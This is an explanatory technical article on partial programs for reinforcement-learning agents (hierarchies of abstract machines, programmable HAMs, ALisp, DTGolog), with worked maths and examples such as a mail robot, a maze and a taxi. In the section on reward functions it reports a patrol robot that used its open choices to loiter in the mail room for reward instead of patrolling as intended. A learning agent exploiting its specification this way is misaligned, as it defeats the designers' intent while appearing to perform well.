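# Partial programs that constrain agent behavior: hierarchies of abstract machines, ALisp and DTGolog

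## What a partial program is

A partial program is a program for an agent, such as a robot or software that acts on its own, in which the designer fixes some of the behavior and explicitly leaves the rest open. A learning or planning algorithm then makes the open decisions, looking for the choices that earn the most reward. Hierarchies of abstract machines, ALisp and DTGolog are three languages for writing such programs, developed in artificial intelligence research between 1997 and 2002. Their main purpose was speed, since an agent with fewer behaviors to consider has less to search through. Restricting an agent to what its program allows might also make it safer and easier to predict, but that is harder to assess than the gain in speed.

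The office robot that Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues (2000) describe in *Decision-Theoretic, High-level Agent Programming in the Situation Calculus* makes a good first example, because so little of its program is open. It carries mail from a main office to people's rooms. Its designers knew perfectly well how to deliver a letter. They did not know in which order the robot should serve people, since that depends on how urgent each person's mail is and how likely each person is to be in. In plain words instead of the original's logical notation, the program runs roughly like this:

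```
while someone has mail waiting and the robot has not yet tried them:
    choose one such person p          <- open
    deliver_to(p)

deliver_to(p):
    pick up p's mail
    go to p's office
    hand over the mail
    return to the mail room
```

The line with "choose" is the only gap. The condition about people the robot has not yet tried is also a restriction, because without it the robot might keep going back to the office of somebody who is out.

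A calculation about reward fills the gap. Each successful delivery earns points, which fall steadily to zero at that person's deadline. A delivery might start at 30 points and lose a tenth of a point per unit of time. In one test, Ray had high priority and Craig low. The robot went to Ray first when he was likely to be in. When the designers lowered that probability without changing the program, the robot went to Craig first.

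A *choice point* is a place where a partial program allows several continuations without specifying which to take. A *completion* is a rule that specifies which option to take at every choice point in every situation. For the mail robot, "always serve the nearest person" and "serve Ray first unless it is already late" are both completions. With five people there are 120 fixed orders of delivery, but there are more completions than that because the next choice may depend on the time and on who was absent.

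"Situation" needs some care here. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, define it as a *joint state*, the pair

$$\omega = (s, \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the environment and $\theta$ is the state of the running program: the line it has reached, the contents of its memory, and the stack of subroutines it has entered but not finished. A completion is then a function $\pi$ that assigns to each joint state at a choice point one of the options available there. Their example is a taxi. The program fixes that the taxi drives to a passenger, picks the passenger up, drives to the destination and lets the passenger out. It leaves open which passenger to serve next and, at each step of a drive, whether to go north, south, east or west. Suppose two passengers are waiting on opposite sides of town. Nothing on the streets shows which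 of them the taxi has set out to fetch, because that fact exists only in the program's memory, and yet the right turn at the next corner depends on it. Russell (2013), in the keynote *Life*, makes the same point about navigation in general: being on the way to a place is not a state of the world.

A partial program can leave open everything, nothing, or anything in between. One of Russell's slides shows an endless loop that picks any one of seven basic actions at each step (four moves, do nothing, pick up, drop off), so it rules out nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell, 1997) gives a slightly tighter program, "repeatedly choose right or down", which rules out every behavior that ever goes up or left. The mail robot has far less freedom than that, and a program without choice points has exactly one completion. Boutilier and colleagues think the most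 useful programs usually lie between the extremes.

Tightening a program can rule out the best behavior. The mail robot serves one person per trip, so it can never take two letters at once to neighboring offices, however much time that would save. This makes no difference if the robot can hold only one item, but if it can hold several, the best completion of the program may be worse than the best behavior the robot is physically capable of. Boutilier and colleagues accept that risk to get a problem small enough to solve.

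### Rewards, values and decisions of different lengths

The standard model of an agent's problem is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a numerical reward $R(s,a)$ for taking $a$ in $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

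*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses a small grid world of four rooms connected by hallways. Each cell is a state, and the actions are up, down, left and right. An action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

A *policy* says what to do in each state, $a = \pi(s)$. To compare policies one has to add up rewards that arrive at different times, and the usual method is a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

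$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

In the four rooms, $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a ten-step delay cuts the value of the goal from 1 to about 0.35. Discounting is a convention, and some work on partial programs doesn't use it. Boutilier and colleagues add up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, and Marthi and colleagues do so over programs that are certain to end.

The *Q-value* of an action is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards:

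$$Q^\pi(s,a) = E\left[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi \,\right].$$

Someone who knew the Q-values of the best policy would have no planning left to do, because picking the action with the highest Q-value in every state is optimal. *Q-learning* estimates these numbers from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. The agent keeps a table of guesses. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in $s'$, it corrects one entry:

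$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right].$$

The bracket is the gap between the old guess and a slightly better informed one, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The step size $\alpha$ sets the fraction of that gap to close. Say the old guess is 0.4, the move earns no reward, and the best entry for the next cell is 0.8. The better informed guess is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and with $\alpha = 1/8$ the entry moves from 0.4 to 0.44. Over many visits, information about the goal spreads backwards through the table, one cell at a time.

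All of this assumes that every decision lasts one time step, but decisions in a partial program can last longer. The mail robot makes a whole trip, short or long, between one "choose a person" and the next. Suppose one office is 3 steps away and another 12, each delivery pays 10 points on arrival, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent that counted each delivery as a single step would rate the two equally. Discounting by the actual number of steps makes the near delivery worth 8.1 points when the robot chooses and the far one about 3.1. The far trip also delays everything after it for longer.

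A *semi-Markov decision process* (SMDP) is an MDP in which one decision may take a variable number of steps. In place of $P(s' \mid s,a)$ it has a joint probability $P(s', k \mid s, a)$ of ending up in $s'$ after $k$ steps. Q-learning needs only a small repair, which Sutton and colleagues write as

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o) \,\right].$$

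Here $o$ is the extended course of action, $r$ is the discounted reward collected while it ran, and $k$ is the number of steps it took. When every action lasts one step, $k$ is 1 and this is ordinary Q-learning.

Marthi and colleagues call the following result a basic theorem of the field. Running a partial program in an MDP produces an SMDP whose states are the joint states at choice points, and the program's completions correspond to the policies of that SMDP. Existing SMDP methods therefore apply to the problem of finding a good completion.

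### Reward functions, options and finished controllers

A partial program limits what the agent may do, and a reward function determines which of the permitted behaviors is best. They are easy to confuse because the designer writes both and both shape behavior. Changing Ray's priority changes only which of the mail robot's possible behaviors is best. Deleting the one-attempt rule adds behaviors that no reward could have produced while the rule was in place.

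Andre and Russell (2000) encountered this difference in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They wrote a program for a robot that was supposed to patrol four places whenever it had no mail to deliver. Its navigation routine took a destination and left the robot to learn the route. However, the robot could earn the most reward by waiting in the mail room for the next letter. It learned to do so by using the open route choices to stay put, since the navigation routine did not require it to move. When Andre and Russell changed the program to forbid loitering, the robot patrolled as they had intended but earned less reward.

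An *option* is a ready-made way of behaving that the agent can select as if it were a single action. Sutton and colleagues define it by the states in which it may start, the policy it follows while running, and the probability of stopping in each state it reaches. Their "open the door" option can start only where there is a door. The agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. In the four rooms they supplied eight hallway options, two per room, each taking the agent to one of that room's exits. With the goal in a hallway, planning with these options found a complete optimal policy in two rounds of calculation. After the same two rounds, planning with single moves had reached only the cells within two steps of the goal.

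In its basic form an option has no gaps inside it. Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, draws the line there: with options the programmer supplies a complete policy for each subtask, and with a partial policy the programmer supplies only the permitted actions. (Dietterich's own method, MAXQ, instead defines a subtask by a test for when it is finished and a local reward for how it finished.)

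A second difference, which bears more directly on safety, is that options restrict an agent only when they replace its ordinary actions. If they are added to those actions, the agent can still do anything it could do before. Sutton and colleagues show the effect of replacing them by moving the goal to the middle of a room. The hallway options always head for an exit, so an agent with no other actions can reach the goal only by happening to cross it on the way.

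A fully written controller is the limiting case of a partial program, with no choice points. It needs no learning, and its behavior is as predictable as its environment allows. But the designer has to get every decision right in advance and rewrite the code when circumstances change. For example, a hand-coded delivery order that suited Ray's old habits would be wrong once he started working from home.

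### Where the idea came from

Planning researchers had long used hierarchy to handle tasks with many steps. Russell estimates that a human life involves about 20 trillion muscle actions (640 muscles, ten commands a second, a hundred years), and nobody plans in that much detail. In a *hierarchical task network*, the designer supplies a library of ways to break a large task into smaller ones, and the planner picks among them. In Russell's example, getting to San Francisco airport might break down into walking to the station and taking the train. According to Parr and Russell, such planners could produce plans of tens of thousands of steps, when planners without a hierarchy managed only tens.

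Partial programs also draw on work in robotics. Rodney Brooks's layered controllers of the 1980s stacked simple behaviors on top of one another. The later "teleo-reactive" programs of Scott Benson and Nils Nilsson were prioritized lists of condition-action rules that could call other such lists. Both were programs for controlling behavior rather than plans computed in advance, but their designers specified them completely.

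The term "partial program" goes back at least to 1991, when Michael Genesereth and Jane Hsu published a paper under that title. Hsu (1991), in *Synthesizing efficient agents from partial programs*, treated a partial program as a specification of behavior that a designer could extend incrementally. Running one meant proving theorems about what to do next, which could take impossibly long. Hsu therefore compiled a subclass of partial programs into agents that remember only a limited stretch of what they have perceived and so decide within a bounded time. These programs used a logical, deterministic planner, without probabilities.

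At Berkeley, Parr and Russell developed hierarchies of abstract machines by taking something like Brooks's layers and replacing the hard-wired decisions with choices for reinforcement learning to make. Andre and Russell added features of ordinary programming languages and then, in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2002), moved the approach into Lisp as ALisp. In Toronto, Boutilier, Reiter and Mikhail Soutchanski, with Sebastian Thrun of Carnegie Mellon, added probabilities and rewards to Golog, an existing logic-based language for agent programs, to make DTGolog. The DTGolog group criticized earlier work that constrained policies with finite-state machines because it gave programmers no proper language to write the constraints in.

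The two approaches also differ in what the designer has to know. DTGolog computes its choices from a model, so someone must specify how likely Ray is to be in. A Berkeley-style learner can start without that probability and learn from failed deliveries.

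## Hierarchies of abstract machines

A hierarchy of abstract machines (HAM) is a partial program made up of finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is a controller that is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them by fixed rules. In a HAM, a machine can also call another machine as a subroutine, and some of its states do not specify what happens next.

Parr and Russell tried the idea on a maze of obstacle-filled hallways with about 3,600 states. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move up, down, left or right. Each move works 80% of the time, and otherwise the agent slips sideways. Reaching the goal earns 5 points. The discount factor is 0.999, so a delay of a thousand steps cuts that reward to about 1.8. Their program gives the agent a good deal of knowledge about getting down a hallway but none about which hallways lead to the goal.

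### Machines and their states

Every state of a machine belongs to one of four kinds:

- An *action state* carries out one action in the environment.
- A *call state* starts another machine and waits for it to finish.
- A *choice state* lists several possible next states without specifying which to take. This is how a HAM represents a choice point.
- A *stop state* ends the machine and returns control to the call state that started it.

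After an action or a finished call, a *transition function* gives the probability $\delta(m, s', n)$ that a machine in state $m$ moves to state $n$ when the environment is now in state $s'$. This function may depend on only a few features of $s'$, such as a sensor reading. A *start function* picks the state in which a machine begins, also depending on the environment. The HAM consists of one initial machine and all the machines it can reach through calls.

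Parr's 1998 dissertation, *Hierarchical Control and Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, gives a small example of why a designer would want a choice state. A robot enters a room from below and has to leave by a door on the right. One machine moves right or up with equal probability at each step, and another moves right or down. If the robot's sonar detects the top wall, it should clearly switch to the machine that goes down. But if the robot has hit the right-hand wall, it has missed the door, and the better machine depends on where the door is, so Parr puts a choice state there. The program then works for a room of any size, and learning adapts it to the particular room.

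The maze program has three levels. The top level is little more than one choice state, which picks a direction at the start and again at every intersection or corner. The second level has four machines, one for traveling in each direction. In simplified form, each of them looks like this:

```
state          kind      what comes next
choose         choice    follow wall, or back off        <- open
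follow wall    call      at an obstacle: choose
                         at an intersection: stop
back off       call      at an obstacle: choose
                         at an intersection: stop
stop           stop      return to the top level
```

The third level implements the two strategies with single moves. To follow a wall, the agent moves sideways along the obstacle until the way ahead is clear. This is quick, but the agent gets trapped if the obstacle curves around it. To back off, the agent retreats a step, moves several steps sideways and goes forward again. This gets the agent past any obstacle in this maze but wastes time at the easy ones. Each strategy comes in two versions, one for each side, so the full program has four options at an obstacle.

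The transition function uses two simulated sonars. A short-range one detects obstacles in the four neighboring cells, and a long-range one detects intersections and the ends of hallways. The program also uses these readings to leave out pointless options. In the top left corner, for instance, it doesn't offer "up" because the long-range sonar detects a wall above.

The choices can depend on more than the sonar readings, because Parr and Russell assume that the agent knows the complete state of the environment. A completion can therefore back off from one obstacle and follow the wall at another, even if the sonar readings are identical. The designer's rules are easy to reuse because they are general and the agent learns what to choose at each place, but this also means that nobody can tell the agent's route from the program alone.

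### The induced decision process

Finding the best completion of a HAM means solving a decision problem. Parr and Russell construct this problem by combining a HAM $H$ with an MDP $M$ into an induced decision process, $H \circ M$. Its states are joint states $(s, m)$ that pair every environment state $s$ with every machine state $m$. The type of machine state determines what can happen in a joint state.

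In an action state, the environment and the machine move together. If $m$ carries out action $a$, then

$$T'\big((s,m),(s',n)\big) = P(s' \mid s, a)\;\delta(m, s', n).$$

Suppose the machine is in the state "move right". After each move, it enters a choice state if an obstacle lies ahead and otherwise repeats the move. There is an obstacle to the right of the next cell, but the path to the right is clear from the cells above and below. With probability 0.8, the agent advances and the new joint state is (next cell, choose). With probability 0.1 each, it slips and the new joint state is (cell above, move right) or (cell below, move right).

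The other three kinds of state affect the machine but not the environment. A call state leads to the first state of the called machine, and a stop state returns control to the calling machine, which continues with its next step. In a choice state, the decision-maker picks a state from the list, and the machine moves to it with certainty.

In an action state, the agent earns the reward $M$ gives for the action. Internal moves earn no reward, and their discount is 1 because they take no time. Parr and Russell call the result an MDP, but SMDP is more exact because some moves take a time step and others take none. Parr uses that name in his dissertation.

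This process can be far larger than the original problem because it has a state for every pairing of one of the 3,600 environment states with a machine state. It can be reduced because many pairings can never occur and most of the rest involve no decision. Andre and Russell illustrate both points with a machine of four states, one of them a choice state, in an environment of four states, which gives sixteen pairings. The machine always takes a particular action just before its choice state, and that action can lead only to environment states 1 and 4. The choice state can therefore occur only with those two, so the reduced process has two states.

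To remove a joint state that offers no choice, one uses the fact that its value follows from the values of the states after it:

$$V(x) = R(x) + \gamma(x) \sum_{y} T'(x,y)\, V(y),$$

where $\gamma(x)$ is the ordinary discount for an action and 1 for an internal move. Substituting the right-hand side wherever $V(x)$ appears makes $x$ unnecessary. Suppose that after some choice the agent makes three forced moves with rewards −1, −1 and 5, and the discount is 0.9. The reduced process replaces all three with a single decision that earns −1 − 0.9 + 4.05 = 2.15 and discounts everything afterwards by 0.9³ = 0.729.

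Real cases are more complicated because a slip can return the agent to a cell it has just left, making the values of two forced states depend on each other. Parr's algorithm first searches from the starting state to list the joint states that can occur. It then groups connected forced states into regions and solves one system of linear equations for each region.

Parr and Russell write the result as $\text{reduce}(H \circ M)$ and prove that its optimal policy corresponds to the best policy for $M$ among all those that $H$ allows. Each completion of the HAM is also a policy of the induced process, and it produces the same actions with the same probabilities in both, so it earns the same rewards at the same times. Removing a state with only one option eliminates no policy and, because the substitution is exact, leaves the values of the remaining states unchanged. The optimal policy of the reduced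 process must therefore be the best completion.

It also follows that the value computed for a completion is the true expected reward of running it in the original environment. Parr and Russell contrast this with the usual ways of shrinking an MDP, which approximate the MDP and can assign a policy a value it won't achieve. The guarantee covers the average reward and depends on an accurate model of the environment.

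For the theorem to hold, Parr and Russell require the *call graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each machine to every machine it calls, to be a tree. Only one chain of calls can then lead to any given machine, so the machine's state alone determines the whole stack of unfinished calls. Without this restriction, the machines for traveling right and for traveling down could both call the same back-off machine. When that machine reached its stop state, control would have to return to its caller, but the pair (cell, stop state) doesn't record which caller that was. The next step would depend on earlier history, so the process would no longer be Markov.

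A designer who wants the agent to back off in two places has to include two copies of the back-off machine. With such duplication, the program for this one maze contains 37 machines by Andre and Russell's count. Recursion, where a machine calls itself directly or through others, is also impossible.

Parr also assumes that a HAM never runs forever without acting. The definitions don't guarantee this. In a valid program, one machine could endlessly call another that stops immediately, and the agent would stand still.

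### HAMQ-learning

Constructing the reduced process requires knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Parr and Russell's *HAMQ-learning* finds the same solution without them, by updating Q-values only at choice points.

The agent remembers its last choice: the environment state $s_c$, the machine state $m_c$ and the option $a$ that it took. It also keeps two running totals, the discounted reward $r_c$ since that choice, which starts at 0, and the accumulated discount $\gamma_c$, which starts at 1. After every action with reward $r$ it updates them in this order:

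$$r_c \leftarrow r_c + \gamma_c\, r, \qquad \gamma_c \leftarrow \gamma\,\gamma_c .$$

When it arrives at the next choice, in joint state $(s', m')$, it corrects one entry of its table:

$$Q([s_c,m_c],a) \leftarrow Q([s_c,m_c],a) + \alpha\big[\, r_c + \gamma_c V([s',m']) - Q([s_c,m_c],a) \,\big].$$

Here $V([s',m'])$ is the highest Q-value among the options at the new choice. The agent then resets the accumulated reward to 0 and the accumulated discount to 1. This is the SMDP version of Q-learning, with everything the agent does between two choices treated as one extended action.

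With the three forced moves from before, the totals develop as follows.

| | Reward | $r_c$ | $\gamma_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the choice | | 0 | 1 |
| After move 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| After move 2 | −1 | −1.9 | 0.81 |
| After move 3 | 5 | 2.15 | 0.729 |

If the best option at the next choice has a value of 4, the target is 2.15 + 0.729 × 4 = 5.066. If the old entry is 2 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new entry is 2 + 0.5 × (5.066 − 2) = 3.533.

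Calls and returns along the way leave both totals unchanged, since an internal move has reward 0 and discount 1. Andre and Russell's 2000 paper prints a discount of 0 for these moves, apparently by mistake. With that discount, a call to another machine between the second and third moves would reduce $\gamma_c$ to 0. The agent would then ignore the 5 points and everything after them, and the target would be −1.9.

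With suitable exploration and a suitably shrinking learning rate, HAMQ-learning converges to the best completion with probability 1.

### Results in the maze

Parr and Russell first solved the maze by *policy iteration*, a standard planning method that alternates between computing the value of a policy and improving the policy. This took 4,544 seconds on the original problem and 185 seconds on the reduced process. The transformation to the reduced process took another 866 seconds, which they attributed partly to poorly optimized code. The total of 1,051 seconds is less than a quarter of the original time. The comparison slightly favors the HAM, because policy iteration found the optimal policy on the original problem but only a good one on the reduced process.

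The gap was much wider in learning. HAMQ-learning needed 270,000 steps to reach a level that ordinary Q-learning reached after 9,000,000. After 20,000,000 steps, Q-learning still performed worse than HAMQ-learning. Parr and Russell point out that standard speed-up techniques would have helped Q-learning, but they also work for HAMQ-learning.

Parr attributes much of the difference to how the two agents explore. An ordinary learner starts with random moves and can wander around the top left corner for a very long time before it gets near the goal. The HAM agent's program keeps it moving to the end of any hallway it starts down, so even uninformed choices take it across the maze. The HAM agent also has fewer Q-values to learn, because it needs them only at choice points, while Q-learning needs four for every state.

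The machine constrains what the agent does during learning as well as afterwards. An exploring HAM agent picks at random only among the options that the program offers. This matters for safety because a restriction that took effect only after training would not prevent accidents during training.

Parr and Russell measured the speed-up on one maze of their own design, with a program they wrote for it, so the result is weak evidence of how large the speed-up would be elsewhere. They acknowledge that it reflects the knowledge they put into the program. That knowledge was at least fairly generic, since Parr describes the program as "plug and play" for other navigation problems with similar sensors.

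Parr's dissertation includes a way to improve on a solved HAM by relaxing its restrictions. At each step, the agent looks up all the joint states that contain its current environment state. If another machine state has a higher value than its current one, the agent jumps there, as though the program had reached that state normally. Parr proves that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best completion of the HAM, and recommends switching to it whenever the agent has enough memory to store the necessary values.

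The agent already had the best behavior that the HAM allows, so any gain from this must come from behavior that the HAM forbids. A designer who wrote the machines to save time loses nothing by accepting that gain, but one who wrote them to prevent unsafe behavior would have to reject it.

### Skipping internal transitions

Deep hierarchies produce a kind of wasted learning that the 1997 method doesn't address. Bai and Russell's *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* (2017) gives the example of a mobile robot that first chooses a speed, slow or fast, and then a direction. The paper calls such a step from one choice to another, with no action in between, an *internal transition*.

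The value of choosing "fast" is then exactly the value of the best direction at that speed. With $z$ for the stack of running machines, $c$ for the option taken and $z'$ for the stack at the next choice,

$$Q(s, z, c) = \max_{c'} Q(s, z', c').$$

HAMQ-learning nevertheless stores a separate entry for "fast" and moves it gradually toward the correct value. Suppose the best direction has a value of 5 and the entry for "fast" is still 0. With Bai and Russell's learning rate of 0.125, one update raises the entry to 0.625. Their algorithm, HAMQ-INT, computes the 5 directly instead of learning it.

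The algorithm detects internal transitions automatically, using a clock that advances only when the agent acts. If the clock has not advanced between two successive choices, the transition between them was internal, and the algorithm stores a rule for it. The rule records the tests that the program made on the environment during the transition, such as "is the robot at its destination?", and their results. It applies in every other state where those tests give the same results. When the agent needs a Q-value, it follows the stored rules until it reaches choices that lead to real actions, and looks up learned values only for those choices.

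This works because the machines in their version are deterministic between actions. Parr and Russell's original definition allowed random transitions, so a choice could lead to several different next choices. Bai and Russell also dropped the requirement that the call graph be a tree. Their joint state includes the run-time stack, which always shows which machine called which.

They tested HAMQ-INT on Taxi, a standard grid problem in which a taxi picks up a passenger at one of four places and takes them to another. A successful drop-off earns 20 points, a failed pickup or drop-off loses 10, and every other action loses 1. Their program repeatedly chooses between Get and Put. Get drives to the passenger and attempts a pickup, and Put drives to the destination and attempts a drop-off. While driving, the taxi chooses a direction and whether to go one step or two.

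Choosing Get usually leads straight to the choice of a direction, which is an internal transition. But if the taxi is already at the passenger's location, the same choice leads to the pickup action, so a rule has to include the results of the tests.

On average over 400 runs, HAMQ-INT learned considerably faster than HAMQ-learning, which beat Dietterich's MAXQ in the early stages. Bai and Russell mention one advantage of the HAM over MAXQ, that its programs already specify the right order of driving and picking up, which MAXQ had to learn. But the program still allows the taxi to choose Put with nobody on board, drive to the destination and attempt a drop-off. The taxi learns to avoid this only through the 10-point penalty.

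### Robot soccer

The second test was RoboCup Keepaway, a part of simulated robot soccer in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers. A round ends when the ball leaves the field or a taker kicks it, and the reward is the number of time steps until then. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the agent can't keep a table with an entry for every state. Bai, Russell and Chen, in *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Keepaway*, describe the situation by 15 distances and angles and estimate Q-values from these. Their work came twenty years after the maze experiment, and they considered it the first use of HAMs in a very complex environment.

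Each keeper runs a copy of the same program:

```
if the ball is within reach:
    choose: pass or hold                      <- open
        to pass, choose a teammate and a speed    <- open
else if this keeper can reach the ball first:
    intercept it
else:
    choose: stay or move                      <- open
        to move, choose one of four directions
        and a speed                               <- open
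```

The middle branch is fixed, so a keeper who can get to the ball first always goes for it, even if another action would have a higher learned value. When one keeper's program reaches a choice, the others wait, and if several programs reach choices at the same time, the algorithm makes a joint choice for all of them. This creates many more internal transitions, since one keeper may be choosing a teammate while another chooses a direction.

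The main baseline was an earlier method by Stone and colleagues, which learns when to hold the ball and where to pass but uses a hand-written routine to move players into open space. In the original version, each keeper learned separately. Bai and colleagues also built a version in which the keepers share what they learn, and it did significantly better. Sharing therefore accounts for part of the HAM agents' lead over the original method, so the shared version is the fairer comparison.

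HAMQ-learning did worse than that version for about the first 15 hours of simulated play, then did better. HAMQ-INT did best. The HAM keepers did not have the hand-written routine for finding open space and had to learn their own from "stay" and "move". This extra freedom seems to have slowed their learning at first and improved their play later, although the methods differ in other ways too. The takers followed one fixed strategy, so the results don't show how well the learned teamwork would work against opponents who adapt.

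### Constructing machines automatically

People had to write all these machines by hand. Parr and Russell had suggested that learning methods might produce them instead, and Panov and Skrynnik (2018) tried this in *Automatic formation of the structure of abstract machines in hierarchical reinforcement learning*. Their agent controls an arm with a magnet and has to stack metal cubes into a tower. They cluster the agent's situations by the arm's height and whether it holds a cube, and look for a suitable machine for each cluster.

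The search first lists possible arrangements of a limited number of machine states and connects them in permitted ways. It discards machines with unreachable states, machines that can get stuck before the stop state, and machines with loops made only of choices. It then tries each remaining candidate in one cluster, while a machine that allows every action at every step controls the agent in the others. It keeps the candidates with which learning converges quickly. Q-learning then builds machines from these candidates, treating a change to a machine's structure as an action and the agent's performance with that machine as the reward.

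Panov and Skrynnik trained the system on towers of three and four cubes and tested it on a tower of five, where it learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning. They call the experiments preliminary, and for the last stage they had to use a simpler way of combining machines than the one they had designed.

Such a search keeps machines that help the agent learn or earn reward. The reward is its only information about what a designer would want to forbid. Automatically constructed machines could therefore still speed up learning without making the agent safer, unless a person reads them and checks what they rule out.

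*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes HAMs as an early form of programmatic reinforcement learning and covers newer ways to obtain the programs. Some researchers use neural networks to search through possible programs. Others use *foundation models* (large models trained on broad data, such as language models) to write them. A third group trains a neural network to act and then condenses its behavior into a program or decision tree that people can read and verify.

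*ARM-FM* (2025) also uses foundation models to write finite-state machines from a description of the task in words and images. Each state has an instruction in ordinary language, which makes the machines easy to read and modify. These are *reward machines*, which track progress through the task and determine the reward for each step. They look much like HAMs, but a reward machine on its own doesn't restrict the agent's actions.

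## ALisp: choice points in a full programming language

Finite-state machines become clumsy as a program grows. A machine takes no arguments, so a routine for crossing a room needs one version for each direction. It has no memory apart from its current state. A rule that should always apply, such as cleaning the camera lens whenever it gets dirty, has to appear after every state of every machine. Andre and Russell first added ordinary programming features to the machines, then switched to Lisp code.

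### Programmable machines

Their test case was Deliver-Patrol, the simulated building whose robot learned to wait for mail instead of patrolling. The building has similar rooms, each 5 by 5 cells, with furniture that obstructs the robot. Mail appears at one spot, and the robot has to take it to the right place. Extra rewards occasionally appear at four other spots, which gives the robot a reason to patrol them. The robot loses points for collisions. It gets stranded if it doesn't recharge its battery, and it may crash if its lens is dirty. It can move fast and risk a collision, or move slowly and delay the reward. The problem has 38,400 states.

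Andre and Russell's *programmable HAMs* (PHAMs) let a routine take parameters. The routine for crossing a room takes the target door and the speed, and contains a hand-written table that gives the move for every cell. A program can also leave a parameter's value open, so a choice point can cover the speed as well as which machine to run next. One level up, the navigation routine leaves open which way to go from room to room.

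Interrupts and aborts handle conditions that can arise at any moment. The designer attaches a condition and a handler to a call, and the condition stays active until the called routine exits. After an interrupt, the robot resumes what it was doing. The top-level routine uses an interrupt to clean the lens, and the routine for everyday work uses another to deliver mail that arrives during a patrol. An abort, such as the one triggered by a low battery, ends the current activity and passes control to the handler in the calling routine.

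PHAMs also have a finite number of memory variables, each with a finite range of values. Setting one takes no time in the environment. The delivery routine, for example, passes a stored value to the navigation routine.

The complete Deliver-Patrol program has 9 machines, while an equivalent HAM needs 63, many of them with significantly more states. For Parr and Russell's maze, the count drops from 37 with a plain HAM to 7. The HAMs are larger because a HAM can represent a parameter or a stored value only by its position in the program, so it needs a separate copy of a routine for each combination of parameter values, memory contents and pending interrupts. For example, a routine with four possible doors, two possible speeds and one yes-or-no variable needs 16 copies.

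None of this changes what the robot can do or how fast it learns. A PHAM and an equivalent HAM allow the same policies and leave the same choice points, and both speed up Q-learning by the same amount. The savings in Deliver-Patrol come from the restrictions, so the 63-machine version would produce them too:

| | No program | Deliver-Patrol program |
|---|---|---|
| Situations that call for a decision | 38,400 | 7,816 |
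| Q-values to learn | 307,200 | 15,800 |

The program reduces the robot's options from eight moves in every state (four directions at two speeds) to an average of about two per choice point. Andre and Russell ran both this program and a stricter one that left only the speed of each activity open. In results averaged over 25 runs, learning with a suitable program was far faster than ordinary Q-learning.

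They anticipate the objection that PHAMs therefore add nothing to HAMs, and reply that by the same argument Java would add nothing to Boolean circuits. A shorter program is also easier to check. The rule about the lens appears only once in the PHAM. If a designer of the 63-machine version forgets to include the rule after one state, the robot ignores a dirty lens in that state only, and a test could easily miss the error.

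### The taxi program, line by line

ALisp adds choice points to Lisp, a general-purpose programming language, so partial programs can use recursion and complex data structures, which PHAMs lacked. A Lisp expression is a list in parentheses with the operation first, so `(+ 1 2)` gives 3.

Marthi and colleagues wrote their taxi program in ALisp. The taxi moves around a grid, and its moves sometimes fail. Every time step has a fixed penalty, and each successful drop-off earns a reward that depends on how generous the passenger is. After a drop-off, either the episode ends or a new set of passengers appears. The program below is theirs, with the names changed and the statement labels removed. A semicolon starts a comment.

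```
 1  (defun drive-taxi ()
 2    (loop until (shift-over) do
 3      (call serve)))

 4  (defun serve ()
 5    (call fetch (choose-arg (people-waiting)))   ; open: whom?
 6    (call deliver (person-on-board)))

 7  (defun fetch (p)
 8    (call nav (origin p))
 9    (action 'pickup))

10  (defun deliver (p)
11    (call nav (destination p))
12    (action 'dropoff))

13  (defun nav (place)
14    (loop until (equal place (taxi-position)) do
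15      (with-choice (d '(N S E W))                ; open: which way?
16        (action d))))
```

`defun` defines a function. The top-level function repeats `serve` until the episode ends. `call` starts a subroutine and waits for it to finish, like a call state in a HAM. Functions such as `people-waiting` are plain Lisp and only look up facts about the environment.

To serve somebody, the taxi fetches them and then delivers them. In line 5, `choose-arg` leaves open which waiting person becomes the argument of `fetch`, which drives to the person's location and picks them up. `action` carries out a single action in the environment and is the only one of the four ALisp constructs here that takes time. In `nav`, `with-choice` leaves the direction `d` open, and the next line moves the taxi in the chosen direction. This repeats until the taxi arrives.

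Suppose Ann is three blocks away, her destination is five blocks further on, and no move fails. The taxi then takes ten actions but makes nine choices, choosing a passenger once and a direction eight times. An agent without a program would have to choose all ten actions, so the program reduces the number of choices by only one. Its main benefit is that the taxi doesn't have to learn when to pick up and drop off.

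The program makes the taxi carry one person at a time and attempt a drop-off only at that person's destination. Bai and Russell's taxi program allowed drop-off attempts with nobody on board and discouraged them with a penalty, but no completion of this program can include such an attempt. Once the taxi sets out for a passenger, it also can't switch to another. This restriction does little harm here, because new passengers appear only after a drop-off. In a city where calls come in all the time, it could exclude the best behavior.

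However, the program doesn't guarantee that the taxi ever arrives. `nav` allows it to alternate between north and south forever, and only the penalty for each time step discourages this. Marthi and colleagues consider only completions that are certain to end.

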